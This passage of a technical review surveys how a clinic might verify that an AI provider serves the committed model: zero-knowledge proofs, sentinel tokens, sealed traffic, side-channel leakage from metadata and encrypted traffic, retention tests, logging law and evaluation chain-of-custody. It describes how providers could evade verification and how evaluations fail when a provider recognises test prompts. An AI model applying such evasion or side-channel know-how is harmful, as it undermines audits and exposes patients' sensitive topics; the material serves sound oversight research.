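A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it, and it needs no trusted chip. However, these proofs take a long time to generate. Lim and Yong divided a 70-billion-weight model into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random, which took 1,259 seconds. If only one of the other 161 chunks were faulty, the sample would have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it.

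Like most such systems, this one also proves the output of a stand-in for the real model, with the arithmetic converted to whole numbers. In a test on 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text, the stand-in chose the same next token as the real model about 85% of the time. A 240-token summary from the real model would almost certainly contain a token that the stand-in wouldn't have chosen, so an honest provider couldn't produce a proof for it.

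*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks the deployed model itself instead of a stand-in. The provider publishes one commitment to the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing tokens. The server answers normally while recording intermediate results, and a background program then proves a random sample of the operations. It checks each sampled operation on its recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one operation to the next, and it allows only as much rounding error as the number format can produce.

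An accepted proof means that the provider holds a computation that led from this request to this answer under the committed configuration, and that the shares of faulty computation and improperly chosen tokens are below set limits. The default limit for both is a loose 50%. Song points out that a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. The reasoning for this limit is that realistic shortcuts, such as rounding the whole model or swapping it, make far more than half of the operations fail. A limit of 10% would need 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work.

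The 315 samples are 105 from each of three pools: computation on the prompt, computation on the answer, and token choices. If half of one pool is faulty, the 105 samples from that pool all miss the faults with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that restarted 2⁶⁴ times, as in Lim and Yong's attack, would still succeed with probability about 2⁻⁴¹. If the verifier supplies the random number, 153 samples are enough.

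Proving one answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights, using 153 samples, took 450 seconds on a GPU and 570 seconds in all, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The proof was 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor checked it in 11 seconds. In a small test, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including answers from a 4-bit copy of the model and from a server with an altered system prompt.

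Proving 1% of answers would roughly double the computing a provider needs, and proving 0.1%, as in the clinic's example, would add about 10%. Recording the intermediate results slowed a 4-billion-weight model by 1% to 13%. Song also proved a complete answer from that model, but with only six samples, and hasn't yet done so for a closed model of 30 billion weights or more.

### What a FlashProve-Next proof may reveal

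Song lists what a proof may disclose and requires that everything else stay hidden:

| A proof may reveal | A proof must hide |
|---|---|
| The request and the visible answer | Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning |
| Token counts, including reasoning and cached tokens | Weights, internal activity and token scores |
| Finish reason, service tier, backend fingerprint and timing | The number of layers, their width and the number formats |
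| Model updates, maximum sizes, refusal rules and outages | The provider's total number of requests and who shared a batch |

The first row matters most to the clinic. The proof protects the provider's secrets, but whoever checks it needs the patient's message and the summary, so the clinic would have to check its own proofs and pass on the results.

A missing proof can also leak information. If rounding occasionally made an honest answer unprovable, the failures would depend on the model's hidden activity, and someone who sent a million requests could learn about that activity from which ones failed. Song therefore requires honest answers to pass every time. In tests on five models, none of 3.8 million honest results failed. But one default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, produced errors up to 39 times the limit. Providers would have to turn it off before they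 could produce proofs. Turning it off and using a more precise final step together reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

Song's argument that a proof reveals nothing else covers an earlier version, which took more than an hour per answer on a weaker GPU. The argument for the fast version is unfinished. The current design also reveals the rough shape of some models.

### Verification from private inference

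In *private inference*, the provider computes on an encrypted prompt that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to check the computation as well. The user hides three extra tokens, called *sentinel tokens*, at random places in the prompt and sets the model's attention so that they don't affect the rest. A trusted party calculates the correct scores for these tokens in advance. The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to run the right model on every token.

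The scores identify a model precisely. Honest re-runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale, while one more training step changed the scores by at least 471 and 8-bit rounding changed them by at least 3,499. With a 100-token prompt, the provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing the positions of the sentinels.

A provider could still skip part of the work. If it leaves out one token of a 128-token prompt, all three sentinels remain intact 98% of the time. The researchers' other protocol mixes one of 100 noise patterns into every ordinary token, and a small program on the user's side recovers the pattern from the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. However, the program identifies the pattern correctly only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail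 at least one check in a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. The user would have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would again let a provider skip some tokens undetected.

With encryption that splits the prompt between two machines, this protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token from a 7-billion-weight model. That was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, a leading system for zero-knowledge proofs, but a 240-token summary would still take about an hour and a half. The prompt is no longer private if the operators of the two machines collude. The method needs public weights, so it suits a clinic that rents machines for an open model better than one that uses a closed service.

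### Sealed plaintext and later challenges

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designs a system for rival governments to check each other's AI data centres. Small devices called network taps copy the traffic in and out of the AI servers, hash it, and send the verifier only the signed hashes, while the provider keeps the plaintext. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the provider loads the matching plaintext into an isolated evaluation environment inside its own building. Software there re-runs the computation and releases only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

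Each side brings its own hardware to the evaluation environment, and the two sets of results must agree, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The machine that re-runs the model receives the inputs but not the provider's claimed answer, so it can't copy it. To make the re-run exact, the provider logs the batch size and the fixed details of its software. Based on earlier measurements, batch size seemed worth recording only if doing so added little overhead, but a provider that expects to re-run requests needs to record it.

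A mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. Cankaya warns that treating every bug as a violation would destroy an agreement, while excusing every mismatch would let cheats pass off violations as errors. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. The design also relies on guards and inspections at the data centre, and it can't cover a site the verifier doesn't know about.

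As of June 2026, nobody had built the complete system. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise before laboratory testing. Several parts have precedents, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and security teams already use, and the engineering company Amodo Design is working on others. The pieces still to be built include the system's own tap, which would need fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram.

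### Requests and safeguards outside the sample

In IMMACULATE and FlashProve-Next, the provider makes its own commitments, so it could leave some requests out. The clinic can guard against this by drawing the sample from its gateway's list of request identifiers and counting every request without a commitment as a failure. Cankaya's taps would record the traffic whether or not the provider wanted it recorded, which is probably the design's greatest advantage.

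The proofs also cover only the model. Song's version excludes separate classifiers, so the clinic's output filter could be off while every proof passes. A provider could commit to the filter as a second model and prove its answers, which would take more computation. Cankaya's environment could re-run the filter on the sampled summaries. If the filter blocked a summary that the taps had recorded leaving the building, the verifier would have found a failure.

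Someone also has to keep the text until the check. Storing only IMMACULATE's log doesn't avoid this, because the log records which tokens the model chose and so amounts to a copy of the answer. The practical remedy is to check soon. If the verifier drew its sample every night, provider B could delete everything else the next morning, and only about five of the clinic's messages a week would stay longer. But then nobody could go back to last month's requests with a better test, which is one of Cankaya's main reasons for wanting the plaintext stored.

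## What records without text still reveal

Even if provider B deletes the clinic's text every morning, its records still list when each message arrived, how long it was, which model answered it and perhaps a hash of it. Most of these fields depend on the text. This is harmless for the evaluator's 400 test messages, because the evaluator invented them. But the clinic also shares the records of the 5,000 patients' messages so that the evaluator can compare the two groups, and those records could reveal something about what the patients wrote.

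### Token counts and cache reads

In the clinic's example record, 1,536 of the 1,912 input tokens came from the cache. These are probably the standard instructions at the start of every request, which would leave about 376 tokens for the patient's own message. The cached count can also reveal which instructions were used. If the clinic used a longer set for sexual-health appointments, anyone who knew the two lengths could tell which patients had written to that department. Another customer who shares the cache could learn something similar from response times, as the outside tests found.

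Length also carries information about the topic. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) analysed 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A simple statistical model using only length separated harassing messages from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78, and sexual messages from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.75. The *AUC* is the probability that the model ranks a random sensitive message above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

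### The model a router chose

Some gateways read each prompt and send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. They usually log which model they chose, so the log can reveal something about the prompt even without its text. Chen surveyed 11 gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can record the model, time and caller of each request while text logging is off. The gateways OpenRouter and LiteLLM do so by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests.

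Chen ran the collected requests through RouteLLM, an open-source router, set to send half of all ordinary requests to the strong model. Compared with ordinary messages of the same length, RouteLLM sent harassing messages and messages about self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often, and sexual messages 10 points more often. A second router sent sexual messages to the strong model less often, so an observer would have to learn each router's pattern separately.

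The largest gap was for medical requests. RouteLLM sent 19% of them to the strong model, compared with 50% of ordinary ones. A single record still reveals little. If one request in ten is medical, a record naming the weak model raises the probability that this one was medical to

(0.1 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.50) ≈ 15%

Routing decisions can reveal more about a user over many requests. Chen compared users who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests with users who never did. From 20 routing decisions, an observer could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 from message lengths. The observer needed only the number of requests that went to the strong model, which a bill may include. The medical results are provisional because language models assigned the medical labels, about 30% of the labels failed a check, and the AUC fell short of the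 0.75 target Chen had set in advance.

Chen also tried to hide the pattern by splitting each user's requests evenly between the two models, with exactly one of every two going to the strong model, so an observer could learn nothing from the total. But the router still made the first choice in each pair, and the second was always the opposite. An observer who read only the first choice of each pair in an ordered log reached an AUC of 0.73. Equalising the rates for each topic removed the gap for single requests when the topic labels were accurate, but only about half of it when the labels came from a lightweight classifier.

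The clinic's gateway switches to provider B when provider A is overloaded, so its route field depends on traffic and not on what a patient wrote. When a safety classifier triggers the switch instead, the reason for it reveals the message's topic. That reason is useful for test prompts, but a clinic should consider carefully whether to share it for patients' messages.

### Sizes and timings of encrypted traffic

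Services usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used this information in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 phrasings of the question and 11,716 unrelated questions to 28 commercial models, then trained software to tell the two sets of encrypted answers apart. The software scored above 98% for 17 models, where 100% means perfect separation. It scored 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

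McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. The test was too small to establish this. Zero false alarms among 11,716 ordinary conversations would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get an average of 2.6 false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary conversations and catch at most 0.2 target conversations. The method extracts information about the topic, but its accuracy in mass surveillance is unknown.

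Providers can make the pieces harder to read by adding random padding, sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure helped but none was a complete defence. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, fake packets increased network traffic by up to three times, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since deployed countermeasures.

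Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals broader categories of prompt in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts of six kinds, such as summaries, code and mathematics, to ten small models on their own server, and repeated each prompt 100 times. Software identified the kind of prompt 67% of the time from the encrypted answers alone, compared with 17% by chance. It did so 52% of the time from the encrypted requests alone, mostly because some kinds of prompt are longer. The task would be harder on real traffic, because every request in the test belonged to one of the six kinds. The same data identified the answering model more than 95% of the time, so an eavesdropper might learn which model a router chose without seeing any log.

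These results also affect what an evaluator should store. Gao and colleagues could safely record the gaps between tokens because they used their own monitoring prompts. Recording those gaps for patients' messages would preserve much of the information an eavesdropper would have to intercept traffic to get. The wait for the first token and the total time are enough to spot a slow server.

### Expert activity on the chips

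Many large models use only a few of their specialised sub-networks, or *experts*, for each token. Different prompts use different experts, and the GPU's activity counters show how much work each expert does. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to look for harmful requests without reading them. For each request, it measures how a GPU's threads are distributed among the experts while the model processes the prompt, and a simple classifier turns the distribution into a risk score. In tests on four open models, with kinds of harmful prompt that the classifier hadn't seen, the AUC was always above 0.91.

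Lv and colleagues then tested what else could be learned from the counters. They wrote medical prompts from invented clinical notes and trained a model to reconstruct each prompt from the counters. The model recovered none of the names, dates, ages, clinical values or conditions exactly. A language model judged 54 of the reconstructions and found no sensitive fact in any of them, though with that many cases the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The reconstructions shared some general medical vocabulary with the original prompts, but little else.

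Predicting a broad attribute was sometimes possible. Lv and colleagues trained classifiers on some medical scenarios and tested them on others:

| Attribute | AUC on new scenarios |
|---|---|
| Related to cancer | 0.746 |
| Recent or acute illness | 0.429 |
| High severity | 0.448 |

The last two are no better than guessing. The cancer signal is real but weak. When the classifier was at least 90% confident that a prompt was about cancer, it was right 52% of the time, while 31% of the prompts were about cancer.

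The privacy result applies to one method of reconstruction. The detection result is a reason for caution, because counters that can separate harmful prompts from near-identical harmless ones contain information about meaning. Someone with suitable labels could train a classifier for other topics. Weak signals may also add up over a patient's messages, as Chen's routing decisions did. A provider could run the harm classifier itself and give the evaluator only the risk scores, or the number of requests that score above a limit.

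### Guessing the text behind a hash

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can check a guess at the original text by hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. Suppose the clinic's patients check in with a standard form whose only variable part is a four-digit code, and a record contains a plain hash of the completed form. Someone with a blank form can fill in every code from 0000 to 9999 and hash each version. One of the 10,000 hashes will match the one in the record, revealing the patient's code. An ordinary laptop can calculate them all in well under a second.

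Even a long text can be guessed from its hash if most of it is predictable. If the form also asked for the patient's birthday, there would be 365 × 10,000 = 3.65 million combinations, which is still few enough to try them all. Hashing the text in sections makes guessing even easier. If a record included the block hashes from vLLM's prefix cache, and the birthday and the code fell in different blocks, someone could guess them one after the other in at most 365 + 10,000 = 10,365 attempts.

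The remedy is the random number that the evaluator used in the first section to commit to its test questions. For each message, the clinic's software generates a secret random value *r* and publishes

commitment = H(r ‖ message)

If *r* has 128 bits, someone trying every code with every possible *r* would need about 3 × 10⁴² attempts. The clinic reveals *r* only if a verifier picks this message for a check. Each message needs its own *r*. If messages shared an *r*, identical messages would have identical hashes, and anyone who obtained *r* could start guessing again. When the clinic deletes a message, it should also delete *r* so that nobody can use the remaining hash to test a guess.

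The gateway receipts that Wang and Tian designed contain hashes of the request and the answer. Someone who knows that a request was one of two candidates, and knows the other data that went into the hash, can hash both candidates and see which one matches. Wang and Tian's security analysis covers this attack, which works without breaking the hash function or the encryption. They therefore prove that their protected channel reveals nothing beyond what the receipts and the network traffic already disclose, including the route, the token counts, the price and these hashes. The customer's software could prevent this attack by sending a random value with each encrypted request for the attested program to mix into both hashes. The software would then have to keep that value to check the receipt.

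### Planting a marker and searching for it

A provider's claim that it keeps no text covers places an outsider can't see, such as memory, log files and backups. A practical test is to send a message containing a unique marker and search for the marker afterwards.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested software that runs models on a person's own computer. They put a new random identifier in each test prompt, long enough that it was very unlikely to appear by chance. They confirmed that the identifier was absent, sent the prompt, and then searched the program's memory and files for it.

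After each answer, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt were still in memory. When 12 users sent prompts to the same running program one after another, 110 copies remained at the end, containing the prompts of 11 users. The program copied the text while reading the request, adding the chat template and preparing the input, then released the memory without overwriting it. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the software to wipe some of these places, which cut the copies to 78 and the amount of text by 69%, but they could still recover prompts from 11 users. Moving part of the model to a GPU didn't solve the problem either, because the CPU still prepared the text.

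By default, the version of LM Studio the researchers tested wrote prompts to a log file, where the markers remained readable days later. After they turned off the "logSensitiveData" setting and restarted the program, they found no markers in any file they searched. They found none on disk for Ollama.

A search for readable text can miss text stored in another form. The engine llama.cpp can save the state of a conversation and load it later. Much of that state consists of the model's numbers, so the search might pass over it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one customer with a valid key could load another customer's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other customer's marker.

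Provider B could let the clinic's evaluator run a similar test:

1. The evaluator sends an invented message with a new marker through the clinic's account and asks for the marker in the summary, so that it appears in both the prompt and the answer.
2. Provider B deliberately writes a second marker to one log, to check that the search works.
3. After the promised deletion time, someone searches the logs, crash reports, backups and monitoring systems for both markers.
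4. The search includes compressed files, token numbers and plain hashes of the markers.

Finding the first marker disproves the claim, but not finding it is evidence only about the places and forms searched. Wang and Tian ran a smaller version of this test on their gateway, with markers in the prompt, the answer and the provider's password. The operator of an ordinary gateway could see all three, but none appeared in the data that the protected design passed to its operator. Their receipts still contained hashes, which a search for the readable marker can't detect.

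### Legal duties to log and to delete

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Article 12 obliges providers of these systems to set up continuing record-keeping. The system must record relevant events automatically, and providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act doesn't generally require the logs to contain prompts or answers. One exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, whose logs must include the input that produced a match.

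These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The clinic's summariser could fall into the second group if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

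A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for complying. Punzi and colleagues warn that it may not get the technical information it needs from the model's provider. Six of the ten fields in the clinic's example record can come only from provider B, so a supplier with this duty would need a contract requiring B to deliver them.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, limits what the same records may contain. Its principle of *data minimisation* limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long an organisation may keep it. Both apply to records as well as text. A time, a route and a token count are personal data if someone can link them to a patient, and a record that discloses a patient's condition may fall under the stricter rules for health data. The clinic can comply with both laws if it logs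 events, separates them from patients' names where it can, and sets a deletion date that meets the six-month minimum.

A promise to delete text after 30 days is weaker than never storing it, because a court can order a company to keep the text. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. OpenAI said that the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because it didn't store their text.

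### The case for keeping some text

Some failures are visible only in the text. In 2025, for example, Thai words appeared in Claude's English answers, and Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its search for the cause. Evaluators also need text to measure a filter's error rate or to apply a better test to old conversations, and providers can use it to notice misuse spread over many accounts. Methods that avoid text still depend on it at some stage. Lv and colleagues needed labelled prompts to train their classifier, and Chen could measure the leak in routing logs only because the conversations were public.

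The strongest argument for keeping text is that people harmed by a mistake may need it to establish what went wrong. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy, the summary omits it and the doctor prescribes the wrong drug. Without the message and the summary, nobody can establish whether the patient or the model left out the allergy. Someone should keep both, but it needn't be provider B or the evaluator, because the clinic has its own reasons to keep them in the patient's medical file. If provider B signs a commitment to each summary, the clinic can later prove which text it received.

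Other failures need someone outside the clinic to see text, and several arrangements limit how much. In *volunteered feedback*, a doctor who notices a bad summary chooses to send it in. This is a good way to find faults and a poor way to count them. If 2% of summaries are bad, and doctors report 20% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, the bad ones make up

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 29%

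of the reports. A small random sample, with patients' consent, would give a fairer estimate of the rate.

*Short retention* keeps all the text for a few days or weeks and then deletes it. The period has to be longer than faults usually take to surface. Anthropic needed more than a week to find one of its 2026 bugs, so a one-day limit would have erased the first examples, though the fault was still producing new ones. A rare mistake that a patient notices a month later would need a longer period.

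*Restricted access* either lets a few named people read the text and logs each reading, or keeps the text sealed for later checks, as in Cankaya's design. It protects against curious staff but not against a court order.

The records themselves can be made coarser, at some cost to the evaluator:

| Field | Coarser version for patients' messages | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Ranges, such as 1,537 to 2,048 | Exact checks of the bill |
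| Time | The hour | Matching a request to a brief fault |
| Token-by-token timing | First-token wait and total time | Detail about uneven generation |
| Cached tokens | Whether the cache was used | The exact amount of reuse |
| Model chosen by content | Weekly totals for the whole clinic | Comparisons between single requests |
| Expert activity | Number of requests above a risk limit | The chance to try a new classifier |
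| Hash of the text | Commitment with a secret random value | Checks without the clinic's help |

The evaluator can keep every field in full for its own test messages. Comparing providers A and B on the patients' messages needs little more than the provider, precision and filter outcome, and totals for the week would be enough.

Whatever the clinic keeps also needs a deletion date, because operators often set one for text but forget to set one for the records. Chen found that the self-hosted version of the logging tool Helicone deletes request and response text after three months but sets no limit for metadata, and that LiteLLM by default never deletes its spending logs.

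## Linking a published evaluation to the service in use

The clinic probably chose its model partly because of someone else's evaluation, such as the safety report the developer published at release. Suppose that report gives a refusal rate of 98% for harmful requests. The clinic can't tell from its own records whether that figure applies to the system that summarises its patients' messages unless the developer also recorded exactly what it tested.

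### What the link consists of

A *chain of custody* is a checkable link from the system someone evaluated to the system a provider is serving. It exists if the evaluation report names a *snapshot* (an exact version that the provider will never alter), customers can call that snapshot, and anyone who receives a response can trace it to the report on the system that produced it.

A published evaluation can be hard to link to the service in use for several independent reasons. A report may give only a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers several versions. A provider may name the snapshot but later retire it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a company can roll back its own software but not a model that its supplier has stopped serving. Tracing a response to a particular model is hardest, because the model name attached to the response is only the provider's own statement. According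 to the conference summary *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), the Oxford researcher Ben Bucknall compared this to the early internet, where senders could put a false source address on their data.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the idea an exact form. Let *i* be a model's public name, *c* the circumstances of a request (time, region, account, route), and r(i; c) the configuration that answers. The name is *stable* over a set of circumstances C if there is one configuration *s* such that

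r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A safety claim is *bound* if the name it uses for a system refers to the same system in every circumstance where people will rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system someone tested, but nobody can recover which system that was. At the clinic, the model's name refers to a 16-bit version at provider A and an 8-bit version at provider B, so a claim about "the model" is unbound even within a single morning. A claim about "the October release at provider A, at 16 bits" might stay bound for weeks if A doesn't change the rest of its stack.

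### The Silent Updates Scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) reports a search for this chain in public documents. A *silent update* is a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They scored seven hosts of other companies' models on four separate questions.

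The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the fewest points (8) and OpenAI the most (23). The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals:

| What the developer makes public | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
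| Which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| Which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| A way to trace a response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

An *alias* is a name that a provider can point at a newer version. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't score routing because none of the providers discloses in its responses which route a request took.

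OpenAI published a forty-page report on GPT-5 with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify which snapshot was tested, so it doesn't link the scores to the model customers call. Anthropic came closest to providing that link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed identifier. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those figures may describe a system no customer used.

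Better links are technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions callable, so an evaluator who saved the hash could test the same version months later. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision it uses. The hash and the precision are still the hosts' own statements, which attestation could strengthen.

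The host matters because the same model can have different retirement dates and safeguards on different platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's platform listed it until 10 September. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, which OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

One person did all the scoring. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers again. The study covers only public documents and ordinary customer access, much of it from May 2026, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct, and a company with a zero may keep excellent internal records. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because a single counterexample would overturn each one and the researchers looked for counterexamples in archived pages, software documentation and appendices.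 The middling counts are less certain; for example, the paper gives both three and four as the number of developers that document behaviour changes in existing versions.

### Dated names that still don't fix the system

Even if every developer named a dated snapshot in its reports, evaluators would still depend on that name leading to the same system each time. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this by collecting 69,600 observations of the system fingerprints that OpenAI returns for six model names over two months. No name, not even a dated snapshot, was stable enough to tie a claim to a single system. Some of the fingerprint changes may reflect only harmless maintenance.

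The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* describes a case where the difference mattered. In June 2026, its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter. Eleven other models graded the answers, and the median grader judged 57% of OpenRouter's answers harmful, compared with 12% of Google's. The author then pinned requests to each of two OpenRouter routes that reported the same dated version. One route complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent.

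Compliance on OpenRouter under that dated version also changed over twelve days. A simpler automatic test measured it at 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. With 100 requests, sampling error is about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain the fall. A changing mix of routes might explain part of it. The evidence covers one model on one gateway, with a system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible, and relies on OpenRouter's own route labels. The paper presents this as proof that such gaps exist and doesn't estimate how common they are.

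Other services look steadier, at least over short periods. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports sending 100 test questions to four providers five times a day on two consecutive days, 4,000 calls in all. No provider gave exactly repeatable answers, but each one's behaviour on the second day matched the first. An evaluator could reasonably treat a result as current for a day, but two days of testing can't support a claim about the following month.

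### Variation without an explanation

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reviews the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and finds that none meets its full standard for a chain of custody. Among other things, the standard requires that the evaluated system be versioned, that customers can see a version identifier, and that there be a clear account of which behavioural changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier claims.

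The researchers also ran four small probes of live services. One looked at answers that steer a user away from an unsafe request without refusing it. Another compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within a single deployment. The last repeated the same prompts over 30 days with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the time.

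The outside testers couldn't tell what caused the variations. As in other outside tests, a different answer on day 12 could come from new weights, a new filter, a hidden prompt or just a different batch. An answer that is safe in English and unsafe in another language could come from the model or from a filter that works best in English. Without a link to the evaluated system, there is also no baseline for telling whether the safety report describes the behaviour on day 11 or on day 12.

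Sometimes the provider can explain why an endpoint changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that regularly samples an endpoint's answers and raises an alarm when their distribution shifts. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A record with a field for the chip type would have shown the switch without anyone asking Parasail. In November, the monitoring service had raised an alarm almost every time it sampled one model at another host, DeepInfra, but none for the same model at the developer's own endpoint. When an endpoint is that unstable, users can't tell from an alarm whether there was an update or only ordinary variation.

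### Changes that should reopen an evaluation

Rules such as the EU's AI Act use terms like "substantial modification" without tying them to clear behavioural limits. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model it promised. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague terms:

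| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | A new release refuses far fewer harmful requests |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a set limit | Update the documentation | Summaries become much shorter under the same version name |
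| Component change | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget | Disclose the change within a fixed period | The output filter goes from version 5.2 to 5.3 |

The researchers offer example thresholds only as illustrations, and drift is the hardest to set a limit for. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple measure. Sort each version's responses into outcomes such as "answered" or "refused", then calculate

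D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. A positive D isn't necessarily bad, because some changes are improvements, but it shows which requests someone should inspect.

In the Gemini test, 36 of 100 outcomes changed between the first two runs on OpenRouter, giving a D of 0.36. Compliance was 57% both times because 18 answers changed in each direction. Random sampling alone can cause that much change, so an evaluator should first measure D between two runs of the same version. D also does not detect changes within an outcome. For example, if a new version leaves patients' allergies out of its summaries, the outcome is still "answered".

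The component trigger would cover some of the incidents described earlier, including Anthropic's two deliberate changes to Claude Code in 2026, both of which are on the list. It would have missed the company's 2025 compiler bug, because compilers aren't listed and nobody there knew about the fault. Only a drift test could have caught it. Quantization isn't listed either, so a provider that moved from 16 bits to 8 would have to disclose this only if behaviour changed by more than one of the other limits allowed.

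Fixes also count as changes. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating whole systems, treats every improvement as a new claim that needs its own evidence, but it doesn't require evaluators to rerun every test. If the clinic's filter changed, the evaluator could repeat the filter tests and keep the summary-quality scores, as long as the new filter blocked about as many summaries as the old one. Good earlier results don't justify skipping the new test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that testing a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

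Like other outside tests, a drift test can fail if the provider recognises its prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

### Terms of service that discourage testing

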